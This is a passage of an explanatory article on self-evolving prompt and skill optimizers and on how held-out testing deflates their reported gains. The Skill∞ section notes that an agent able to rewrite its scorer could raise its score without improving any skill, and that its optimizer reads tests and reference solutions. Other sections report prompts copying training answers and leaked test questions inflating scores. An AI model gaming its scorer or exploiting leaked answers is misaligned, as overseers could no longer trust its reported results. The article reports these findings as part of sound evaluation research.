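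Only the two hyper-mutation operators change mutation prompts. The harness picks each of the nine operators with equal probability, so hyper-mutations make up about two in nine changes. With 25 tournaments per generation, a full run includes roughly 110 to 170 hyper-mutations, or two to three for each of the 50 places in the population. Mutation prompts therefore evolve much less than task prompts.

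### The GSM8K record and the ablations

Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. Both results are now of historical interest because GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a GSM8K sample correctly without an evolved prompt in the self-correction tests of the same year.

Even in 2023, the 3.7-point gap was too small to rank the two methods, because the 80.2% comes from OPRO's developers, and the two groups got different results with the same model and the same well-known prompts. "Let's think step by step" scored 66.5% in Promptbreeder's tests and 71.8% in OPRO's, while APE's phrase scored 77.9% in Promptbreeder's tests and 58.8% in OPRO's.

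The winning prompt was the single word "SOLUTION", which contains no advice about reasoning. It may have worked because that heading often precedes a worked solution in training text. A person would probably have preferred another, longer prompt that evolved on GSM8K, an instruction to use full sentences and neat, legible working, because it looks much more like good advice.

Fernando and colleagues also tested 2,000 starting prompts without evolving them. These reached 65.5% on GSM8K, so evolution added 18.4 points. On the other seven benchmarks it added between 0.3 and 4.3 points, averaging about two. Fernando and colleagues report that scores kept rising throughout a typical run, unlike APE's.

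Removing the self-referential parts of the system one at a time lowered performance in nearly all cases. The largest loss came from removing the varied starting prompts, so rewriting mutation prompts helped less than varying the starting prompts did. On GSM8K, however, drawing random mutation prompts for the starting population lowered the score.

The search also depended heavily on the problem description people supplied, and Promptbreeder did not evolve a good prompt when that description was bad. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 66.6% with a poor description and 57.7% with a misleading one.

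The self-reference ends at $H$, which people wrote and which never evolves. Another prompt could rewrite $H$, but someone would have to write that prompt too, and the same is true of every level added above it. Promptbreeder also starts each new task with a fresh population, so improvements to the mutation prompts in one run don't carry over to the next.

### An optimizer that edits its own instructions

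SePO (Self-Evolving Prompt Optimization), from June 2026, avoids the extra levels by having the optimizer edit its own instructions. Tao and colleagues point out that an optimizer is also a model with a system prompt and a task, which is to improve other prompts. The procedure that improves a task prompt should therefore be able to improve the optimizer's prompt too.

Let $\tilde p$ be the optimizer's system prompt, $p$ a task prompt, and $E$ a batch of results obtained with $p$. The optimizer reads $p$ and $E$ and writes a new task prompt $p'$. In simplified form, SePO searches for

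$$\tilde p^{*} = \arg\max_{\tilde p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{acc}(p') - \mathrm{acc}(p)\big], \qquad p' = \mathrm{LLM}(\tilde p, p, E).$$

An optimizer prompt scores well if the task prompts written with it are more accurate than the ones they replace. Promptbreeder does not score its mutation prompts separately when it selects units.

SePO runs in two stages. In the first, which Tao and colleagues call pre-training although no weights change, the harness draws an optimizer prompt from an archive, and the model follows that prompt to write an improved version of it. The second stage, called fine-tuning, keeps the best optimizer prompt fixed and uses it to improve a task prompt for one task. Each stage has five generations that each produce two new prompts, so at most five self-edits can build on one another.

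The archive starts with one prompt written by hand. A child prompt joins if it scores at least as well as its parent on the same batch of examples, so an edit that has no effect can get in. In the second stage, the optimizer receives 16 examples at a time, about half of them failures. Tao and colleagues include successes because an optimizer given only failures tends to overcorrect for rare cases.

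The probability of choosing prompt $a$ as the next parent is

$$P(\text{choose } a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_a - s_{\max}}{\tau}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{(1+c_a)^{0.4}},$$

where $s_a$ is its score, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score in the archive and $c_a$ is the number of children it already has. The value $\tau$ is two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, but never less than 0.05.

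For example, suppose the archive holds three prompts with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and only the third has children, three of them. Then $\tau$ is 0.133, and the probabilities of being selected are 18%, 37% and 45%. If the third prompt had no children either, its probability would be 59%. The formula favors prompts with high scores and few children, but gives every prompt in the archive some chance of selection.

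The hand-written optimizer prompt tells the model to study successes and failures, propose edits and select the best ones. The evolved prompt adds five principles. One is to avoid telling the task model to be concise, since it needs to write out its steps to calculate accurately. Others are to avoid asking it to guess hidden rules to match a test case, and to avoid sweeping rewrites that break something that worked. These principles carry over into the task prompts. For example, the evolved prompt for AIME forbids guessing an answer from how "nice" a number looks.

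### How much self-editing adds in SePO

Tao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to answer the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the prompts. Besides AIME, GPQA and MBPP, they tested on 4×4 Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on colored grids. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs. On ARC-AGI-1, the model gets three attempts at each puzzle.

| Version | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPQA | MBPP | Sudoku | Average |
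|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written task prompt | 57.55% | 37.30% | 76.46% | 91.20% | 96.95% | 71.89% |
| SePO without the archive | 57.24% | 41.58% | 73.74% | 91.10% | 99.55% | 72.64% |
| SePO without self-editing | 62.81% | 39.76% | 76.21% | 95.95% | 99.95% | 74.94% |
| SePO, self-editing on one task | 60.94% | 37.46% | 76.72% | 95.55% | 99.80% | 74.09% |
| SePO, self-editing on four tasks | 64.22% | 43.39% | 78.18% | 96.20% | 99.90% | 76.38% |

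The full method gains 4.49 points over the hand-written task prompts. If the optimizer can't edit its own hand-written instructions, the average is still 74.94%, so ordinary search accounts for 3.05 points of the gain and self-editing for 1.44. Without the archive, the search always continues from the latest prompt and the average falls to 72.64%, so keeping several prompts to return to matters more than evolving the optimizer.

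Half of the 1.44 points comes from ARC-AGI-1, where self-editing adds 3.63 points. It adds 1.97 points on GPQA and makes almost no difference on MBPP and Sudoku. On AIME it adds 1.41 points, which is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test.

Self-editing on only one task gave a lower average (74.09%) than no self-editing (74.94%). Tao and colleagues believe that using several tasks helped the optimizer learn something more general, though a difference of this size may also be partly chance.

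They also tested whether the optimizer's skill extends to new kinds of task by removing related tasks from the first stage. Accuracy fell by 1.30 points on AIME, 4.95 on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.66 on GPQA. SePO still beat the hand-written task prompts, which they take as evidence of a general skill at writing prompts. But if these losses are measured from the scores in the table's last row, SePO would score about 62.9% on AIME, 38.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and 76.5% on GPQA, compared with 62.81%, 39.76% and 76.21% for the optimizer that never edited itself. On Sudoku, which was never part of the first stage, the unedited optimizer did as well as the evolved one. The benefit of self-editing therefore seems to come mostly from practice on related tasks.

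The first stage cost \$37.14, or \$7.43 for each of the five tasks. The second stage cost another \$2.41 to \$15.51 per task. The budget for the version without self-editing did not include the extra money for the first stage, so a longer ordinary search might have narrowed the gap.

The full method raised the average from 67.95% to 70.08%, a gain of 2.13 points, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the prompts. If self-editing accounted for the same share of the gain as before, it added about 0.7 points.

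### Evolving the method for writing skills

Two later systems apply the idea to skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. The instructions for improving skills are themselves a skill, called a meta-skill. Skills can contain scripts as well as text, so these systems can evolve code as well as prompts.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the meta-skill into five files. Each file covers one question: how to diagnose a failure, which earlier attempts to consult, how many new versions to try, what edit to propose, and how to carry it out. One frozen model, Gemma-4 31B, performs all five roles.

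MetaSkill-Evolve has a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, the five roles diagnose the agent's worst failure on a training batch and write up to three new versions of the skill. A new version can become a parent only if it scores higher than the old one on validation problems. After every two fast rounds, the slow loop collects the recent diagnoses and results into a report that resembles a failed task. The same five roles read this report and rewrite all five files of the meta-skill.

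To judge a meta-skill $m$ attached to a skill $s$, Wang and colleagues use its meta-productivity, the expected gain per new version:

$$P(m \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(U(s'_k) - U(s)\big)\right].$$

Here $U$ is a skill's accuracy and $s'_1, \dots, s'_K$ are the new versions. If a skill scores 50% and its three new versions score 56%, 50% and 47%, the estimate is one point. A skill with a lower score but higher meta-productivity may be a better place to continue the search.

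This measure has only a small influence on which skill the system develops next. The harness ranks candidates by

$$U + 0.5\,\hat P + 0.25\,N,$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated meta-productivity and $N$ is 1 for a skill it has never chosen, 1/2 for a skill it has chosen once, and so on. An average gain of six points adds 0.03 to the ranking, whereas never having been chosen adds 0.125 compared with having been chosen once. The slow loop also has no step that tests a rewritten meta-skill before the system starts using it.

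Wang and colleagues tested the system on OfficeQA (questions about office documents), SealQA (questions that require web search) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks).

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Hand-written skill | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
| Evolving skill, fixed meta-skill | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Evolving skill and meta-skill | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

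The last step adds 6.38, 8.05 and 1.92 points. The 1.92-point gain, on ALFWorld, is consistent with a difference of one episode in 52. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting the meta-skill, because the setup with a fixed meta-skill also allows only one new version per round and no borrowing between branches of the search.

The OfficeQA results are also hard to reconcile. When Wang and colleagues removed only the borrowing between branches, accuracy fell to 39.84%, but the version lacking both borrowing and meta-skill updates scored 48.94%. The main experiment ran for five rounds with two rewrites of the meta-skill. A longer run, with six rounds and three rewrites, scored 48.94% on OfficeQA, the same as the version with no rewrites. Its accuracy on SealQA held up better, at 44.14%.

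*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), from largely the same group as SePO, leaves much more of the procedure open to change. Its meta-skill tells an agent to study past attempts, diagnose failures, write one or two candidate skills, evaluate them, have a separate reviewer check them, and choose what to keep. The agent can rewrite any of these steps when it improves the meta-skill.

Skill∞ scores a meta-skill by using it to improve several skills from start to finish. If $q$ is one such job, $s_q^0$ the skill at the start and $s_q^{*}(m)$ the skill at the end, the meta-score is the average gain:

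$$S(m) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\Big(S\big(s_q^{*}(m)\big) - S\big(s_q^0\big)\Big).$$

If one skill rises from 20% to 60% and another from 50% to 60%, the meta-score is 0.25. Unlike meta-productivity, the meta-score is based only on the final result, not on failed versions along the way. The harness can also use it to test each new meta-skill before the agent adopts it, though the test takes many tokens. A single improvement to the meta-skill used about as many tokens as optimizing eleven ordinary skills.

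In one case, the agent rewrote its rule for selecting candidates. On a task to export the parts of a 3D scene, the agent had followed the original meta-skill and accepted a new version that only tied with the old one and still had the same geometry error. The agent added a rule that a tied candidate must show progress on the failure it was meant to fix. The meta-score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The next candidate meta-skill tied with this one, so the agent applied the new rule to it, checked the 3D task and accepted the candidate because the error was gone. Two more candidates brought no further change. When the agent later used the finished meta-skill on 83 tasks, it selected 54% of tied candidates, compared with 83% under the original.

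On those 83 tasks from SkillsBench, which covers eight fields of work, the agent passed 45.5% of trials without a skill and 56.4% with skills written by people. Skill∞ reached 55.9% with its original meta-skill and 60.7% with the improved one. The 4.8-point gain from self-improvement equals about four tasks. Performance rose by 24.0 points in mathematics, 22.2 in media and 11.4 in software engineering, but fell by about three points in cybersecurity, three in natural science and five in industrial tasks.

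The comparison with human-written skills needs some caution because the meta-skill lets the optimizing agent read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks. In the 3D example, the agent found the correct rule partly by reading the program that generated the right answer. Both versions of Skill∞ have this access, so it does not explain the 4.8-point difference between them.

### What people still decide

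All four systems leave some of the procedure outside the loop.

| Part | Promptbreeder | SePO | MetaSkill-Evolve | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's instructions | Evolve | Evolve in the first stage | Evolve | Evolve |
| What rewrites those instructions | Fixed prompt $H$, or a new start from the problem description | The optimizer itself | The same five roles | The same agent |
| Order of the steps | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Mostly open |
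| Selection rule | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed formula | Open |
| Scorer | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Set of tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |

An optimizer that rewrites its own prompt still depends on fixed text that people wrote. SePO has no hyper-mutation prompt, but its optimizer always receives its material through a fixed message template, which determines what information it can use, including the mix of successes and failures. None of these experiments shows that Promptbreeder was limited by its fixed $H$.

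The choice of tasks also shapes what the optimizer learns. For SePO's first stage, another model rated how relevant each candidate task was to the five benchmarks. Tao and colleagues chose the size of the task mixture based on its results on the training problems for AIME and ARC-AGI-1. Their optimizer improved most on ARC-AGI-1, which was in the mixture.

Skill∞ is the only one of the four in which the agent can rewrite the selection rule. The drawback is that the agent reads the rule and is supposed to follow it, but no program enforces this, whereas in Promptbreeder ordinary software runs the tournament and the model cannot skip it. Tao and colleagues list the system's dependence on a model's ability to follow long instructions as a limitation. A reviewer, which is also a model, checks that a new meta-skill keeps its essential duties, including the review itself.

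Skill∞ prevents the agent from changing the scorer, because an agent that could rewrite it could raise its score without improving any skill. The method also works only for tasks with automatic tests, since both the ordinary scores and the meta-score come from those tests. Without them, Skill∞ cannot measure whether a new skill, or a new way of writing skills, is better.

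## How much of the reported gain survives a fair test

Automatic tests make prompt evolution possible, but the winning prompt's score usually overstates how good the prompt is, because the harness keeps whichever candidate scored best, and a candidate can score best partly through luck.

### The luck of the winner

Suppose a harness tries 50 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of four points, so some prompts will score well above 80% and others well below. If $a$ is the true accuracy, $n$ the number of questions and $N$ the number of prompts, the highest score will average about

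$$a + c_N \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

where the square root is the standard error and $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 prompts $c_N$ is 2.25, so the winner will score about 89% although it is no better than the others.

Adding questions reduces this overestimate more than testing fewer prompts does. Testing 25 prompts instead of 50 would reduce it from nine points to about eight, while using 500 questions instead of 100 would reduce it to four.

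The calculation assumes that luck affects each prompt's score independently. In practice, most prompts get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong, so their scores vary less and luck adds less to the top score. Some prompts are also truly better than others, but picking the highest score still favors the lucky ones.

A held-out set removes this bias because its questions were not used to choose the prompt. The winning prompt in the example would average 80% on new questions, with a standard error of four points if there are 100 of them. The bias returns if researchers run several searches and publish the one with the best held-out score, because they are then selecting on that set too.

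### A deep-research agent on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured how much of a gain disappears on new tasks. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. GEPA rewrote the agent's two prompts, one for planning and writing the report and the other for searching. The reward was zero if the answer was wrong, and otherwise depended mainly on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims.

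GEPA had 24 training tasks to learn from and 24 validation tasks for choosing the best version. The final test used 500 tasks on 254 topics that appeared in neither set.

| Tasks | Starting prompts | Evolved prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The held-out gain has a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107, so the improvement is real, but it is only about two fifths of the gain measured on the validation tasks. Reports got better on 287 tasks and worse on 147.

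Selection noise is large enough to explain most of the gap. Rewards for single tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. GEPA chose among seven versions, and the best of seven equally good ones would score about 0.08 above its true average by chance. The chosen version scored 0.093 lower on the held-out tasks than on the validation tasks. The rest of the gap comes from the starting prompts, which did slightly worse on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones.

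Lumer and colleagues ran the whole search two more times. The gains were 0.290 and 0.147 on validation data, but 0.130 and 0.112 on held-out data. The method improved held-out scores every time, but validation overstated the gain by anywhere from 0.034 to 0.160, so no fixed adjustment would correct a validation score.

They also considered whether the gain came from answers copied into the evolved prompts. Nearly half the prompt text was training questions with their answers and sources. Yet on those 24 questions the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the agent passed the check for a correct answer equally often with both versions of the prompts. The copied answers were also unlikely to have inflated the validation score, because the training and validation tasks shared no topics.

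Lumer and colleagues then deleted the copied material and kept only the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the page supports it. On 100 held-out tasks, the average reward was 0.684 with the starting prompts, 0.731 with the rules alone and 0.767 with the full evolved prompts. They conclude that a person could get much of the gain by writing the rules by hand. But the confidence intervals for both increases include zero, and because the rules came from the search, the experiment does not show that a person would have thought of them.

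Another comparison varied the feedback during the search, with two searches per condition. With separate comments on each aspect of the citations, the gain on 120 held-out tasks averaged 0.075. With only a single number, reward rose by 0.040 in validation but fell by 0.021 on the held-out tasks. Scoring every attempt three times did not help; the held-out gain was 0.059. Repeated scoring makes the judges more consistent, but the choice is still based on the same 24 tasks.

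### Repaired and spoiled answers

An average would not show the 147 tasks that got worse. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) recorded such changes question by question, as one can also do for the answers that self-criticism corrects and spoils. If a new prompt corrects $R$ wrong answers and spoils $G$ right ones, the net change is $R - G$ and the total number of changed outcomes, which the paper calls churn, is $R + G$.

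GPT-5 rewrote the prompts over at most three rounds, and two smaller models answered the questions. The table shows some of the results on held-out questions. In Hearsay, the models decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

| Test and task model | Before | After | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 69.4% | 8 | 9 |
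| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 71.4% | 73.5% | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 75.1% | 77.2% | 31 | 23 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 42.9% | 66.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | 44.7% | 71.1% | 10 | 0 |

Only the changed answers help decide which prompt is better. If two prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to make an answer right as to make it wrong. A split at least as uneven as IFBench's 12 to 2 would then occur about 1.3% of the time, so the gain there is probably real. A split like the one on MMLU would occur about a third of the time.

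Churn also determines how large a held-out set must be. If a fifth of the answers change, about 850 questions are needed to clearly distinguish a three-point gain from zero. Many differences between prompt optimizers are smaller than three points, and most of the tests that measured them used fewer than 850 questions.

Some outcomes change between runs because of the task model's randomness. When Mitra and Mahmud tested one unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench questions, one outcome changed. With an edited prompt for the same model, ten changed, so the edit probably caused most of those changes.

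Across 17 searches that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on held-out questions. The largest gap was on Hearsay, where GPT-4.1 mini rose from 76% to 96% in validation but answered only one more of the 49 held-out questions correctly. The optimizer also received the validation questions as feedback, so fitting to them may have added to the usual selection noise.

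Mitra and Mahmud also showed how much leaked test questions can raise scores. They ran a small diagnostic with an earlier version of their optimizer on Hearsay, which scores only the yes-or-no answer. The starting prompt scored 68.8% on 64 test questions. The evolved prompt scored 73.4% when the optimizer never saw those questions and 95.3% when it received them as feedback. Copied answers did not help the deep-research agent, probably because it already answered most questions correctly and lost reward on its citations.

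In a comparison of five runs with and five without the information, telling an optimizer which answers its last edit had turned from right to wrong reduced churn on the training questions from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. Held-out accuracy still fell by more than five points in both conditions.

### Testing every edit before keeping it

A harness can also use separate questions during the search to reject any edit that does not improve the score on them. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, built a system called RSEA around this kind of check. In each round, a frozen model rewrites the agent's strategy, skills and playbook, and the harness tests the new text on tasks that the model did not learn from. If the score has not fallen, the next round continues from the new text. But the harness saves a version as the best only if it scores strictly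 higher than every earlier one, including an empty text. If no version does, the agent runs without any evolved text.

RSEA was compared with two methods that have no gate: Dynamic Cheatsheet, and AWM (Agent Workflow Memory), which writes down procedures from successful attempts. The tests covered household tasks (ALFWorld), customer service conversations (τ-bench) and online shopping (WebShop).

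| Method | Gate | ALFWorld | τ-bench | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evolved text | – | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| RSEA | Yes | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
| AWM | No | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse on WebShop to its lack of a gate. A gate would probably have prevented the collapse, since RSEA's gate rejected every candidate on WebShop and left the agent unchanged. But AWM has no gate either, and it did best on both τ-bench and WebShop, so evolving text without a gate is risky but not always harmful.

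The gate made little difference where the evolved text was useful without it. On ALFWorld, Nguyen and colleagues ran RSEA without separate questions, so it selected the version that scored best on the tasks it had learned from. That version scored 100% on those tasks. On the held-out test, it scored 66.7%, compared with 67.3% for RSEA with the gate and 63.6% for the agent without evolved text.

The gate guarantees a result only on the questions it uses, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as making evolution safe. On τ-bench, RSEA's score on those questions rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but it solved one fewer held-out task than the starting agent. The gate reuses the same questions every round, and each new candidate is another chance for one to pass by luck. They are therefore validation questions, and the final test still needs different ones.

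### When a search can tell good prompts from bad ones

Even a well-designed test cannot help if all the candidate prompts are about equally good. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when a search has real differences to find. Suppose a harness tests $N$ prompts on $K$ questions, with $M$ responses per question. Leaving out a factor close to 1, the expected variance of the prompts' scores is

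$$\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{KM} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

In the first term, $p$ is the chance that a given prompt solves a given question, and the bar denotes the average over all prompts and questions. This term is noise from randomness in the responses, and it shrinks as the total number of responses grows. The second term measures the true differences between prompts, where $p_i$ is the true accuracy of prompt $i$ and $\bar p$ is their mean. The search can make progress only if the second term is large enough to distinguish from the noise.

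The differences between prompts were much larger than the noise on IFBench's training questions, but smaller than the noise on AIME mathematics problems. Adding more AIME problems also reduced the true differences. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 60 percentage points on each problem but tie at 50% over both.

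Gao and colleagues therefore keep only a few training questions on which the prompts truly differ. They test 16 prompts many times on each question, subtract the estimated noise, and choose the set of questions with the largest remaining variance. They then use reinforcement learning to train a model to write better prompts for a frozen task model. Unlike the systems described earlier, this one changes the prompt writer's weights.

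The table shows results with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, as the task model. The training problems came from AIME 2024.

| Method and training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.0% | 40.7% |
| GEPA, all 30 problems | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all 30 | 47.2% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-ranked pair | 54.0% | 45.4% |
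| Reinforcement learning, another high-ranked pair | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, one problem | 47.8% | 41.3% |

Two problems worked better than 30, but one was too few. Using a different single problem lowered the AIME score to 45.0%. Results also depended heavily on which pair was used, so the seven-point gain may not be typical. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B model, the best pair raised the AIME 2025 score by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered the score on a later HMMT contest.

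On IFBench, training on all 64 questions worked best, raising the starting model's score from 35.0% to 39.5%. Training on a single question raised it only to 35.4%. A prompt that helps a model obey one formatting rule tends to help with others too, so the differences between prompts do not cancel out across questions.

The case for large validation and held-out sets still holds despite these results. Gao and colleagues learned from few questions but asked each one more often, which kept the number of responses roughly constant. They tested the final prompts on separate contests. A prompt that improves results on two training problems may suit only those two, as their experiments with a single problem showed.

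### Edits that suit one task and harm another

If different problems favor different prompts, the same kind of edit should help on some tasks and hurt on others. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for this pattern in the logs of three optimizers, MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of prompts from MIPROv2, across five task models and 11 benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded which kind of text increased in the later prompt and how its accuracy differed from the earlier prompt's. They weighted the pairs to adjust for differences in the earlier prompts, such as length and starting accuracy.

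Four patterns remained after they corrected for the many comparisons.

| Type of edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| More reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
| More requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| More irrelevant or redundant material | Tasks done in sequence | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Tasks done in sequence | +6.2 points |

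The second pattern may occur because a model that tries to be brief can skip steps it needs. SePO's evolved optimizer developed a similar rule against telling the task model to be concise.

The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Most of the difference came from MultiArith, and the difference on GSM8K was much smaller. Average accuracy on the arithmetic tasks was already 97%, so edits could lower it far more than they could raise it.

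Gong and Wen describe these findings only as associations. An optimizer may add a reminder because the previous prompt was failing, and it usually changes several things at once. A direct test would add the same reminder to randomly chosen prompts and measure the effect.

### The same computation without evolution

A gain that holds up on new questions may still be a poor use of computation. Huang and colleagues (2023) made this objection to self-correction, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, apply it to systems that evolve an agent's whole setup. They use "harness" more broadly than usual, to include prompts, memory and skills as well as tools and control code. Their main experiments evolve text and code together, and they did not test prompt-only methods such as GEPA.

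They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method had a budget of five rounds or attempts per task. The table averages results across the three models. The first column shows results when the agent had no tests to check its work. The second shows results with tests, counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
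|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original setup | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one setup for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Evolving a separate setup for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The original setup used only one attempt, so it isn't a fair baseline for methods that used five. Without tests, having the model choose among its independent attempts worked better than either kind of evolution. With tests, one attempt using the evolved shared setup solved 69.7% of tasks, only two points more than the original. Most of the apparent gain in the last column therefore came from making five attempts.

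This comparison does not settle whether evolution is worthwhile for a setup that people will use many times. Sampling five answers takes five times as much compute on every new task, whereas the evolutionary search runs only once. An evolved setup could therefore be the better choice over thousands of tasks, even if it loses on the tasks used to evolve it. But it would have to improve results on new tasks, and here it did not. Wang and colleagues evolved the setup on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 and tested it on the other 34, where the average was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

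An evolved prompt can also increase the computation needed for each new task. In a small check in the deep-research study, the agent used about 32% more tokens per question with the evolved prompts, mainly because it retrieved more material. A fair comparison would let the agent use that many tokens with its original prompts too.

Evolution did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Wang and colleagues gave each game a budget of 2,000 actions and let the agent change its setup as it played. The table shows average scores on the 25 public games.

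| What could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attempts | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Attempts and memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Attempts, memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

This is the closest their experiments come to separating text from code. Memory, which is mostly text, accounted for nearly half of Claude's total gain but less than a third of GPT-5.6 Terra's. The rest came from skills, which can also be text, and from tools the agents programmed, such as one that compares successive frames of a game. These results show that an agent can get better at a game during a long run, but they don't show that its notes would help with a different game.

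### Reasoning models and transfer between models

Prompt evolution may help less as models learn to reason without being told to. The instruction "Think step by step" has already lost most of its effect. The Terminal-Bench result is consistent with this, since all three models ran with high reasoning effort and the evolved setup did not help on new tasks. Gao and colleagues' larger gain was on a model that does not reason at length by default, and the best prompt told it to write down every idea, doubt and dead end. Qwen3-1.7B, which does reason at length by default, gained much less, although it is also smaller.

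But GPT-5.4 did gain from the citation rules in the deep-research study, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained from notes about unfamiliar games. Reasoning cannot give a model a rule it has no way of knowing. Prompts now probably help less by telling a model how to think and more by telling it what a particular task requires. These studies used different tasks as well as different models, so they do not isolate the effect of training a model to reason.

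The evidence on moving prompts between models is also mixed. APE's arithmetic phrase did not help on another model, while GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B kept most of their benefit on GPT-4.1 mini. Gao and colleagues' best prompt for Qwen3-4B also improved the larger Qwen3-30B. Transfer is presumably easiest within the same model family, as in that case. Gong and Wen say that optimized prompts often fail to carry over to other models.

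A prompt's failure to transfer to another model can be hard to interpret. When Mitra and Mahmud gave GPT-4o mini an AIME prompt they had evolved for GPT-4.1 mini, its score fell from five of 30 problems to two. But GPT-4.1 mini also solved one fewer problem with that prompt on the same test, so the prompt itself may have been bad. A useful transfer test compares the new model's results with its original prompt, the transferred prompt, and a prompt evolved directly for that model.

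### What a sound comparison needs

- Separate questions for writing prompts, choosing between them and testing the winner. If the optimizer could copy facts into a prompt, the test questions should cover different topics.
- A held-out set large enough to detect the claimed gain, which researchers use only after they have chosen the prompt.
- Several complete searches, with all their results published. Testing one final prompt repeatedly does not show how much the outcome of the search varies.
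- The number of answers repaired and spoiled, as well as the net change.
- A sensible starting prompt, and a baseline that spends the same computation on independent attempts or revisions with the same feedback.
- The cost of the search and the added cost of each later question, stated separately.
- Tests on a second model if the claim is that the prompt works beyond the model it was evolved for.

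## Whether repeated rounds of improvement compound

A held-out test can show that an evolved prompt or agent is better than the original, but not whether further rounds would bring further gains or whether the system has become better at finding improvements. Writing on recursive self-improvement often conflates these claims. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) define it as a system modifying itself, keeping the changes, and using the changed system for later tasks and further modifications. This definition does not require later modifications to be better than the first.

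### What a chart of gains can show

A system that improved once gains many points on held-out questions in one round and almost none in later rounds. A system that kept improving also gains points in later rounds, even if the gains get smaller. If its improvements made it better at improving, the gains per round might grow, but they might also shrink because the remaining problems are harder.

Larger gains in later rounds don't prove that improvement compounds either, because they may depend on which system is being improved. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call whatever proposes the changes, such as an optimizer with its instructions, the "improver". In their example, systems A and B both score zero, and any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one seems eight times as good, although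 the two are equally good.

The chart also needs to use held-out scores, because selection noise alone can produce a convincing curve. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which no new candidate is truly better than the original. If such a loop tests ten prompts per round and each score has a standard error of four points, its best score will still rise by about 6.3 points in the first round, 1.2 in the second and 0.7 in the third.

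To show that a later improver is better than an earlier one, researchers have to run both on identical copies of one system with the same budget, then compare the results on held-out questions. To show that improvements compound, they have to repeat this test over several rounds and find that the later improver's advantage grows.

### How many studies ran that test

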